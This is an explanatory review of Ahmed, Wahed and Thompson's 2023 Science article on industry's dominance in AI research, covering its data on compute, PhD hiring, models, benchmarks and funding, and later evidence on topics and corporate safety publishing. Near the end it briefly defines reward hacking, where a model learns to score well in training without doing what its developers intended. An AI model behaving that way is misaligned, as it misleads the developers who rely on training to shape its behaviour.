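# "The growing influence of industry in AI research" (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023): its data, its argument and the debate over public computing

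## What the paper measured and what it argued

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* is a three-page article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, published in the journal *Science* on 3 March 2023. Ahmed and Thompson worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Initiative on the Digital Economy, and Wahed at Virginia Tech. They reported that companies had pulled ahead of universities in the data, skilled people and computing power that AI research needs, and in several of the things it produces. They wrote that consumers would benefit but that policy-makers should worry, because "public interest alternatives for important AI tools may become increasingly scarce". The MIT initiative quoted that line in its announcement, also titled *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*.

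*Science* published the paper as a Policy Forum, its format for short articles on policy questions, and the authors put their methods in a supplement. They later described most of the findings at greater length, and named more of their data sources, in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

### Compute, parameters and benchmarks

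The AI models in the paper are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model runs over a body of data many times, and an algorithm corrects the parameters a little at each step. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, as Ahmed and Thompson did, according to Brian Eastwood's account of the paper for MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. A bigger model needs more data and more compute, the computing power used to train or run it. Much of that compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and were first sold for video games.

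Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are standard tests. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image recognition, tests whether a model can name what a photograph shows. The leading model on a benchmark is the one with the best published score at a given time.

Taking part in this research used to be cheap. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger models of its day, for a few thousand dollars on a desktop computer with two GPUs. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports an estimate of several million dollars for training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. It also reports that the compute used in large AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold over about a decade, and that the share of such results from universities fell steeply. In early 2022 the largest freely available language models had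 between 6 and 20 billion parameters, while companies had announced models with 100 to 530 billion.

### The 2020 forerunner

Two of the three authors had already tried to show that this rise in cost changed who does AI research. For *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 selective computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI and 47 covered other subjects, such as software engineering or mobile computing. Ahmed and Wahed treated the 2012 ImageNet contest as a natural experiment. AlexNet won it using deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Almost nobody had expected GPUs to make deep learning work so well, and the discovery affected the AI conferences while leaving the rest of computer science largely unaffected.

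The obvious next step would be to compare the two groups before and after 2012. That works only if they had been moving in parallel beforehand, and Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm that they had. They turned to a technique called the generalized synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison for each AI conference out of the non-AI ones. Their model is

$$N_{ct} = a_c + b_t + \gamma P_{ct} + \lambda_c^{\top} f_t + \theta_{ct} D_{ct} + e_{ct}$$

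where $N_{ct}$ is the number of papers that a group, say large technology companies, had at conference $c$ in year $t$. The switch $D_{ct}$ is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 on and 0 everywhere else, and $\theta_{ct}$ is the effect the authors want to know. $P_{ct}$ is the conference's total number of papers and $\gamma$ its weight, $a_c$ and $b_t$ absorb fixed differences between conferences and between years, and $e_{ct}$ is noise. What distinguishes the method is $\lambda_c^{\top} f_t$: hidden trends $f_t$ that run through the whole of computer science, to which each conference responds with its own strength $\lambda_c$. Once the model has learned those trends from the 47 other conferences, and each AI conference's response to them from the years before 2012, it can predict how many papers the group would have had without the shock. The effect is the average gap between the real count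 and the prediction.

For the 46 technology companies on *Fortune* magazine's Global 500 list, the gap was about 44 extra papers per AI conference per year. These companies averaged only 23 papers across all the conferences and years. The gap was small until 2014, grew quickly from 2016 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Large companies outside technology showed no change. Among universities, the top 50 in the QS world ranking gained about 40 papers per conference per year, those in places 51 to 200 stayed about the same, those in places 201 to 300 lost about 14, and those in places 301 to 500 lost 5 to 6. Companies and elite universities had often gained together, as papers that companies wrote jointly with universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by only about 8.

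The finding that AI conferences changed after 2012 is well supported. Ahmed and Wahed ran the same procedure on two software engineering conferences, where deep learning should have made no difference, and found no effect. They also found none when they moved the assumed date of the shock to 2009. When they split the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, instead of giving every group a full count, companies' combined gain shrank from about 47 papers to 26, and every band of universities below the top 50 showed a loss. They conceded that companies may have moved papers into AI from other parts of computer science, which would lower the comparison figures and inflate the effect in later years.

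It is harder to establish that compute caused the divide. The authors took OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind each year's best-known models and found that, after 2012, company papers at AI conferences rose as compute did, while papers from universities outside the top 100 fell. But the compute series has only one value per year, and salaries, datasets and public excitement grew over the same period, so the regression cannot separate their effects from that of compute. The authors also compared the wording of abstracts at one large AI conference. Deep learning terms and mentions of GPUs carried more weight in technology companies' papers, whereas lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. A shortage of compute would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of people who know deep learning, and the authors attributed the divide to compute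 only "in part".

### What goes into the research

For the 2023 article, Ahmed and Wahed, now joined by Thompson, dropped the causal model and gathered a wider set of descriptive figures. The figures on people come from the Computing Research Association, which surveys North American computer science departments. The share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Over the same period, the share in the life sciences was between 30% and 40%, as the authors noted at Brookings, and engineering was much like AI.

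*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly collection of statistics on the field, uses the same survey and gives figures for years between those two. The share of graduates entering companies rose from 44.4% in 2010 to 65.7% in 2019, while the share entering academia fell from 42.1% to 23.7%. If the two series count graduates the same way, roughly half of the rise since 2004 had happened by 2010, before AlexNet and before compute became expensive. The move into companies therefore has causes older than the deep learning boom, though the boom may have added to it.

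Companies also hired more AI researchers away from US computer science faculties. The number who left for industry rose eightfold after 2006, faster than those faculties grew, but from a low starting point. In their 2020 paper, Ahmed and Wahed cite a count by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of 180 professors whom large companies hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about a dozen a year. Each departure also removes someone who would have trained the next students, a loss that troubled Ahmed when Eastwood interviewed the authors.

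There is no published census of who owns how much compute, so Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used two proxies. The first is model size. Among models tested on ImageNet in 2021, those from industry had on average 29 times as many parameters as those from universities. The second is unmet demand for public computing in Canada, where academic demand for GPUs had grown 25-fold since 2013 and the national platform could meet only about 20% of it.

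The Canadian figures are published in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2022 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2022). Researchers asked for 390 GPU-years in 2013 and 9,980 in 2021, which is the 25-fold rise (a GPU-year is one chip of the kind AI uses, running for a year). Supply grew more slowly, from 259 GPU-years granted in 2013 to 2,187 in 2021. Researchers got 22% of what they asked for in 2021, and the share ranged from 15% to 24% between 2018 and 2022. But the applicants came from every discipline, including astronomy and the humanities, so AI research accounts for only part of this demand. The Alliance also warned that applicants mostly ask for more GPUs than they need and then leave some of them idle.

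For data, the remaining input, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson gave an example rather than a measurement. WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and no university has comparable data to learn from.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson saw money as the underlying cause of industry's growing influence. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while the *Science* article put industry's worldwide spending at more than $340 billion. The ratio is over 200 to 1, but the two figures measure different things. The larger one closely matches a forecast from the market research company IDC (2021), which put that year's worldwide revenue from AI software, hardware and services at $341.8 billion. If the figure comes from there, it covers what customers pay for AI products, 88% of it for software, and very little of that is research. Writing for Brookings, the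 authors made a fairer comparison. Google spent about $1.5 billion in 2019 on DeepMind, its London AI laboratory, as much as all those US agencies allocated in 2021.

### What comes out of it

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson tracked three outputs of AI research, including conference papers and the largest models. At ten leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the year's largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The authors consider size a fair proxy for a large model's capability, so they treat the figures on models as a measure of capability as well as expense.

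The last output is the leading model on each of 20 benchmarks, which cover image recognition, translation, language modelling, sentiment analysis, robotics, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. The Brookings essay describes the same rise as going from 26% in 2013 to 90% in 2022. The two sources agree closely on the recent share, but the size of the rise depends a good deal on the starting year.

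Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson count joint work with universities as industry work in both their paper and benchmark data, so a paper by five professors and one Google engineer is an industry paper. This rule affects how large industry's lead looks, because most of the growth that Ahmed and Wahed found in 2020 came from joint papers.

### From the figures to the warning

These numbers alone are not enough to show that anything has gone wrong. Companies also lead in the expensive stages of drug development. Thompson told Eastwood that universities can afford to look for new drug targets while companies can afford clinical trials, and that research as a whole does not suffer from this division. The *Science* article's argument depends on AI being different from drug development.

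Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson began by arguing that companies choose topics with an eye to profit, and that some research that would serve the public, such as work on public health or on making models fair, earns little. Writing for Brookings, they added a worry taken from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu that companies may prefer systems that replace workers to systems that help them. They also cited Joel Klinger and colleagues, who found that AI researchers in companies concentrate on deep learning at the expense of other approaches.

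Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that universities cannot simply take up whatever research companies neglect, because basic and applied research in AI are largely the same activity. They place AI in what the political scientist Donald Stokes called "Pasteur's quadrant", which is research that seeks fundamental understanding and also has a practical use in view. Louis Pasteur founded much of microbiology while trying to stop milk and wine from spoiling, whereas Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought only understanding and Thomas Edison's inventions only practical use. Their example from AI is the transformer, a design for neural networks that researchers at Google Brain devised in 2017. It was basic research, but it went into commercial models almost at once, and ChatGPT runs on it. When discovery and product are this closely linked, whoever leads in one has power over the other, and universities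 have no separate area of basic research to keep for themselves.

This was a change of mind, or at least of emphasis. In 2020 Ahmed and Wahed still thought companies and universities might settle into different kinds of research, to the benefit of both, and wrote that no concrete evidence yet showed how industry's presence would affect the field. The transformer is good evidence that basic and applied research overlap, but weaker evidence of control, since Google published the design and a different company made the most famous product to use it. The benefit of leading in basic research went more to industry as a whole, or to the companies that could pay for training, than to Google.

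Companies also influence the research agenda through benchmarks. Researchers tend to work on whatever improves scores on the prominent ones, so Ahmed argued that if companies set the benchmarks and hold the top scores, young academics will follow their lead instead of thinking about a problem differently.

On oversight, the authors argue that outsiders can check a company's system for bias only if they can get access to it or build a rival to compare it with. They cite a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had racial and gender bias. Thompson told Eastwood that building a rival is one way to audit a model for fairness, and it is the route that takes resources. Buolamwini and Gebru relied on access instead, and needed only the products and a good set of test photographs, without much compute.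 The example therefore supports a right of access for auditors at least as well as it supports bigger computers for universities, and at Brookings the authors asked for both.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted universities and other public bodies to have enough capability to check what companies build and to offer an alternative where the aims of industry and society diverge. They proposed public computing and data, money to keep professors in their posts and easier immigration for researchers. They did not want companies to do less. Thompson told Eastwood that industry's skill at AI research "isn't something to vilify", since it brings cheaper and better products, and the three researchers pointed out that most academics now build their models in PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Meta and Google developed and then gave away. They did not specify how much research should happen in universities,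 and they wrote at Brookings that a public counterweight is unnecessary wherever the aims of industry and society coincide.

The Brookings essay discloses that FutureTech, the MIT project behind this work, receives funding from Accenture, Microsoft, IBM, the foundation Good Ventures, the MIT-AF accelerator, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. Microsoft is one of the companies whose dominance the authors describe. It had more papers at the top AI conferences between 2000 and 2019 than all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges in Ahmed and Wahed's data combined. The warning about industry dominance is unflattering to Microsoft, but the proposed remedy could benefit both Microsoft and IBM, since they sell cloud computing, which the authors want governments to provide to academics.

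## How large industry's lead is, and by which measures

The size of industry's lead depends heavily on the measure. Most of the figures in the 2023 article end in 2020 or 2021. Since then, companies have pulled further ahead in building AI models, but universities still write most of the research papers.

### Models and compute

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, meaning models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 95 such models for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, companies working with universities produced 5, other organisations 2, and universities alone 1. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. Since 2014 Google has produced 191 notable models,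 while Tsinghua and Stanford, the most prolific universities, have produced 26 each.

Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. This selection could favour companies, because a firm with hundreds of millions of users can make a model notable just by putting it into a product. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in an earlier collection of about 650 models by removing those that had qualified only through wide use or a prominent deployment. They then defined large-scale models as the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period. University labs produced around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81%.

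The choice of models cannot explain such a steep fall, but the study is not fully independent of the 2023 article. Thompson co-wrote both, and both use data on large models from a collection that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022.

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at more ordinary research. They collected the theoretical top speed of the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Teams with a company author had hardware about five times as powerful as other teams', and around 30% of them had better hardware than the best-equipped university team. The gap was much wider among the largest models. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels) from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Even with access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory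 in the United States, its makers used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model.

Besiroglu and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to test whether academics were leaving expensive topics. They counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, covering the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Where such words were 10% more common, the share of papers from university-only teams was 1.73% lower. The association was strongest in language subjects, where the share was 2.76% lower for language modelling and 2.43% lower for natural language processing as a whole.

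These effects are modest. Even a 30% rise in compute words would go with a fall of only about 5% in the university-only share, far less than the collapse in large-scale models. The word list also includes "size", "memory", "days" and "costs", which are common in cheap research too, although Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that the pattern survived reasonable changes to the list. The correlation also doesn't show which came first. High costs may have driven academics out of a topic, or companies may have moved into topics where they expected their compute to be useful. The study is strong evidence that universities have stopped building large models and weaker evidence that they have left whole fields.

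### Testing the 2023 measures

Industry's 96% share of the largest AI models, the highest figure in the 2023 article, is based on very few models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson took the ten largest models of each year and averaged industry's share over three years, so the 96% probably represents about 29 models out of 30, and the 11% for 2010 about three. Ranking by size also favors developers with more money, since the largest models are mostly the most expensive. This weakness in the method does little to weaken the conclusion, because the longer list of notable models now gives almost the same result. Companies developed, alone or jointly, 92 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or 97%.

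The article also used model size as a proxy for capability, which has since become less reliable. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks because its makers cleaned and selected their training data carefully.

Size is a loose proxy for compute too, so the 29-fold gap in model size on ImageNet need not mean a 29-fold gap in computing power. For many neural networks, the compute $C$ needed for training is roughly

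$$C \approx kND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training examples the model processes, and $k$ depends on the model's design. Suppose a company and a university train models of the same design on the same data, and the company's model is 29 times larger. The company then needs 29 times the compute. But the Brookings essay advises that data should grow along with the model. If the company also uses 29 times as much data, it needs $29 \times 29 = 841$ times the compute.

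The 29-fold figure could therefore greatly understate the gap. It could also overstate it, because $k$ varies. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any one input, so a very large model can take fairly little compute to train. Others apply the same parameter at many points of an image, so a small model can take a lot. A few giant models can also pull an average far above what most company teams use. The five-fold difference in hardware at NeurIPS is probably a better guide to the gap between typical company and university teams, though it leaves out how long each team ran its machines.

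The benchmark figures have a different weakness, which is that a lead of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a lead of ten points. Industry's 91% share of the time in the lead since 2020 therefore doesn't show how far behind the best university models were. The 91% also includes models that companies and universities built together. In sentiment analysis, the task of recognising the emotional tone of a text, universities led 77% of the time until 2017, and companies "alone or in collaboration" have led all of the time since 2020. That is a real change, but universities may share part of the later lead.

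Joint work matters most in the count of conference papers, where industry's share reached 38% in 2020. The article reports that other definitions of an industry paper gave much the same results. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined who leads this joint work. They used authors' affiliations to find 1,919 papers written jointly by companies and universities, out of 20,549 from two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. In about 80% of the joint papers the first author, who normally does most of the writing, worked at a university, so most of them look more like university research with company help than the reverse. They also trained a language model to recognise joint papers from their abstracts. It was right 61% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time.

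Yamauchi and Katsurai's data also cover years after the 38% series ended. The share of joint papers rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Across all 14 years, they classed 18,353 papers as having no company involvement, which leaves at most 11% with a company author. That is far below 38%, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the lower one averages over a long period and covers two conferences instead of ten, and the software that read the affiliations sometimes missed them. The fall after 2021 suggests that industry's share of conference papers did not keep climbing as its share of models did.

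### How much of the money is research

The widest gap in the article, between industry's worldwide spending and that of US agencies, has the weakest basis. The $340 billion for industry may come from IDC's forecast of AI revenue or from a later estimate, in which IDC (2022) put AI software alone at more than $340 billion for 2021. IDC's later total for that year, $383.3 billion, covers "both AI centric and AI non-centric applications", so it includes software in which AI plays only a supporting part. A narrower IDC count, of spending on AI systems, came to $85.3 billion for the same year, according to FutureCIO's *Insights, efficiency and innovation to fuel AI investments*. These two totals from the same market research firm differ more than fourfold, and how much of the money paid for research is a separate question.

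*Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, a US government survey report from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports that companies with ten or more employees funded $29 billion of AI research and development in the United States in 2021. That is about 19 times the $1.5 billion from US agencies, whereas the 2023 article's figures imply a ratio of more than 200. Industry's lead is still very large, and companies with at least 250 employees carried out 89% of the work. The ratio is rough because corporate research and development includes a good deal of product engineering and the public figure leaves out defence.

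The gap also depends on the region. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cited an estimate that private investors supplied 67% of AI investment in the European Union and public bodies 33%. For comparison, they noted that companies had paid for roughly half of pharmaceutical research in recent decades, with governments and non-profits paying for the rest.

### Universities write more, and companies disclose less

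Universities publish far more AI papers than companies do. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024. Of those whose authors' employers were known, 68.1% came from universities, 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from companies and 4.6% from non-profits. Industry's share was higher in the United States, at about a quarter. These figures are consistent with industry's 38% at leading conferences in 2020, because they include every journal and minor conference in the catalogue, where companies publish relatively little.

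Until recently, the influence of companies' AI papers made up for their small number. Färber (2023) found that universities wrote the vast majority of AI papers but that papers with a company author received significantly more citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looked at funding instead of authorship and reports that, for 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Company money or staff may have made the papers better, but companies may equally have picked researchers who were already doing well.

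Since then, industry's share of the most-cited papers has fallen sharply. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, Stanford HAI attributes 17 to industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024. The six must be papers written only by companies, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 in 2024 and Microsoft to five. The 2024 figure would be higher under the 2023 article's rule for joint papers. It may also change, because papers from 2024 have had little time to gather citations. Even so, a fall from 19 to 6 is large for this lag to explain, although the numbers are small.

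Companies may have lost ground in research, or they may have stopped publishing their best work. The information they release about their models suggests that secrecy explains much of the fall. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their most expensive models. A company cannot collect citations for methods it keeps secret, however good they are. Companies' share of notable models also rose over the same years, which would be odd if their research had become much worse.

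Companies were already holding back some of their work before this. In a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers from before 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues found 94 that presented a new model and checked whether their authors had released the code. About 81% of all-university teams had. In their regression, going from no company authors to only company authors cut the odds of release by 78%, which lowers the probability to about 49%. The sample is small, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the later figures. The result does not settle the matter, because a company can publish an influential paper without releasing the code, and nobody outside the companies can count the papers they decided not to write.

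Secrecy also makes the 2023 article hard to update. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, largely because the companies most likely to exceed that figure no longer report theirs. Ranking the ten largest models of 2025 would require guessing the sizes of several. Compute is easier to track, since Epoch AI can estimate it from the hardware a company used and how long the company used it or, failing that, from a model's benchmark scores.

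### Where new PhDs go

The 2023 article reported that almost 70% of new AI PhDs entered industry in 2020. That figure comes from the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, which now extends to 2025, but the survey's latest employment results cover all computing PhDs. Among US graduates whose jobs were known, 60.4% went to industry in 2020, 63.1% in 2022, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share rose to 40.1% in 2024 and fell back to 33.1% in 2025.

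These percentages come from 63 departments and schools that reported every year, so changes in who answered the survey do not explain the swings. They leave out graduates whose jobs were unknown, who made up more than a quarter of the total across all respondents in 2025. AI and machine learning are the most common specialties among new computing PhDs, but the percentages for those graduates may still have changed differently from the rest.

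The 63 departments and schools awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020 and 1,351 in 2025, an increase of about half. If industry's share stayed roughly level, the number of graduates it hired also rose by about half. Universities also hired more, though from a smaller base. For computing as a whole, the survey shows no sign that the steep rise in industry's share that the 2023 article found for AI up to 2020 has continued.

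### How the figures change in retelling

Other writers have not always repeated the article's figures accurately. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to "non-defence academic research into AI", and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. In the 2023 article, the $1.5 billion is what agencies outside defence allocated to AI altogether. Those agencies also do their own research, so academics received only part of the money, and the newer wording makes universities look better funded than they were. The DeepMind figure is from 2019, but Chesterman and Loy leave out that date, so readers can't tell that the comparison is between two different years.

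The authors' Brookings essay also describes two of their own results inaccurately. In *Science*, the 38% refers to papers presented at leading conferences, but the essay calls them "submitted papers", a much larger group, since these conferences reject most submissions. The essay also says that industry recruited nearly 70% of "AI Ph.D. holders" in 2020, when the figure covers only new graduates. Taken literally, the essay's wording would mean that companies hired most people with AI PhDs, including professors, in a single year.

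## Whether industry's lead changes what gets studied

Industry's lead matters much more if companies and universities study different things, as Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued they do. Their own figures show who produces papers and models but not what the papers are about, so for evidence on topics they relied largely on one earlier study, *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020).

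### How varied AI research is

Klinger and colleagues worried that deep learning might become hard to abandon despite its weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data and energy. They compared it to the car's combustion engine, which beat steam and electric designs early on and was hard to abandon even after its environmental harm became clear.

To find out whether research was narrowing, they downloaded 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. They then ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. After they removed uninformative groups, 557 topics remained, such as online advertising and MRI scans.

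They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is high when research is spread evenly over the topics. Weitzman's measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling index combines evenness and difference:

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the research and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is large when the two rarely appear in the same paper. A field with only two topics, at a distance of 1, scores 0.5 if research is split evenly between them and 0.18 if the split is 90 to 10.

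The diversity of AI research, measured by balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The timing is not clear evidence that companies caused the levelling off, because their share of AI papers was also growing while diversity rose.

Klinger and colleagues next drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, some with company authors and some without. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. The result was weaker when they compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published. Of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, 15 were negative, but only five had a t-value beyond 2, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance. Nine of the 18 include a separate term for each organisation, which absorbs any fixed difference between companies and universities,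 so they are of little use for measuring that difference. Two of the other nine pass the threshold. Companies may resemble one another so closely that their combined research is narrow, even if a single company is not much narrower than a university with the same output.

After the same adjustments, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organisations with the least diverse research, alongside Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide.

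The topics differed more clearly. Company papers more often covered language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware behind deep learning. Papers without company authors more often covered health care, pandemics, law and ethics, and methods outside deep learning. Most of these differences are what one would expect if companies follow profit, but academics wrote relatively more about self-driving vehicles, and companies wrote more about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

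Companies accounted for less than 20% of participation in AI papers, so their choice of topics could not narrow the field much. Klinger and colleagues suggested that companies also influence other researchers. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after adjustment for topic and year, and 60% of them had a university co-author. But Klinger and colleagues called their analysis descriptive and acknowledged that they "tacitly assume" that companies are shaping the field. Their study is good evidence that companies work on different topics, but they did not test whether companies changed what others study.

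### The case for a division of labour

A difference in topics may even be a good thing. Companies have the compute and data to make a promising method work at scale, while academics can spend years on ideas with no obvious use. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, was a mathematical curiosity for decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. On this view, narrow company research does no harm as long as universities cover the rest, and Klinger and colleagues' lists of topics suggest they partly do.

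*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, provides the best evidence for this view. Among papers published in 2015, those by company-only teams were 74% more likely than those by university-only teams to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. In a separate list of 173 influential language and vision models, 25 of the leading models in 2022 came from company teams and 2 from university teams.

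Academic teams scored higher than company teams on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual the combinations of works in a paper's reference list were. By 2020 the median score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of company teams. The gap remained after adjustment for subfield, team size and the authors' seniority. Teams of academics and company researchers gained in citations but were less novel than academic teams.

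These results suggest that companies had not yet crowded out unusual academic research, but other researchers may not be building on it much. In other sciences, unusual papers often become well cited eventually, but the academic AI papers remained behind in citations. Company teams also cited other company teams disproportionately, which Liang and colleagues called an "industry bubble". A division of labour works only if each side uses what the other finds, and the citations suggest that companies use academic research less than academics use company research.

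The novelty score also loosely indicates, at best, whether universities are still pursuing alternatives to deep learning. One of the highly unusual papers that Liang and colleagues mention applies a type of neural network to chest X-rays, which is a new use of deep learning rather than an alternative to it. Scores also differed more by subfield than by employer. In Liang and colleagues' full model, the gap between robotics and language processing was about 46 points, compared with 21 between academic and company teams. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson could accept all these findings, because they doubted whether universities would keep the means to do such work.

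### What companies publish about safety

Research on AI's harms is a harder test of the division of labour, because companies know their own products best but may have the most to lose from the findings. Nur Ahmed returned to the question in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024), which defines responsible AI research as the study of AI's ethical, social and legal sides. Of 519 companies that held a US patent in AI and had published at least one AI paper, only 34.5% published anything on responsible AI between 2010 and 2022.

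That percentage gives a company with a single AI paper as much weight as Google. A comparison of the 100 leading companies with 100 leading universities is more informative. On average, the companies devoted a smaller share of their research to responsible AI than the universities did, although IBM, Google and Microsoft published it at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Companies' share of papers at the main AI conferences rose from 29% to 37% between 2018 and 2022, but at three conferences on responsible AI it stayed between 20% and 23%. Half of the 50 most cited papers at those three conferences had a company author. Companies wrote mostly about technical problems such as making a model's decisions explainable, while academics wrote more about human rights and AI's effects on society.

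The study covers only peer-reviewed papers, and it identifies responsible AI research with a classifier trained on papers from three conferences on ethics and society. It therefore misses much of what AI companies call safety research. The authors praise Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles, but their count excludes it because Anthropic released it as a preprint.

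For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected a wider sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The sample included research that Anthropic and OpenAI had published only on their websites. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, which gave the universities the equivalent of 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

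Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The companies concentrated their safety research on testing and alignment (training a model to behave as intended), while ethics and bias had become largely an academic subject.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-stakes problems that arise once people use a system, such as "misinformation", "clinician" or "persuasion". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained any of them. The rates per 1,000 papers below are calculated from their counts.

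| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Hiring and marketing | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

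Universities gave medicine and misinformation nearly three times as much attention as companies did. Companies wrote about accuracy, including the problem of chatbots inventing facts, twice as often as universities did. Both groups published little on persuasion and other influences on behaviour, with almost no difference between them.

These counts are rough. The search terms for medicine include "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so they could miss a paper about patients or diagnosis. The terms for influence on behaviour include "reward hacking", which is largely an alignment problem, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The 4% and 6% suggest that both shares are small, but a different list of words could easily change the gap between them.

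Commercial interest explains the companies' side of this fairly well. Alignment makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, so a company has good reason to pay for it, whereas a study showing that its product misleads patients might help somebody sue. This is close to what Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson predicted, except that companies have good reason to fund some kinds of safety research but not others. The interests of companies and the public overlap a good deal on alignment.

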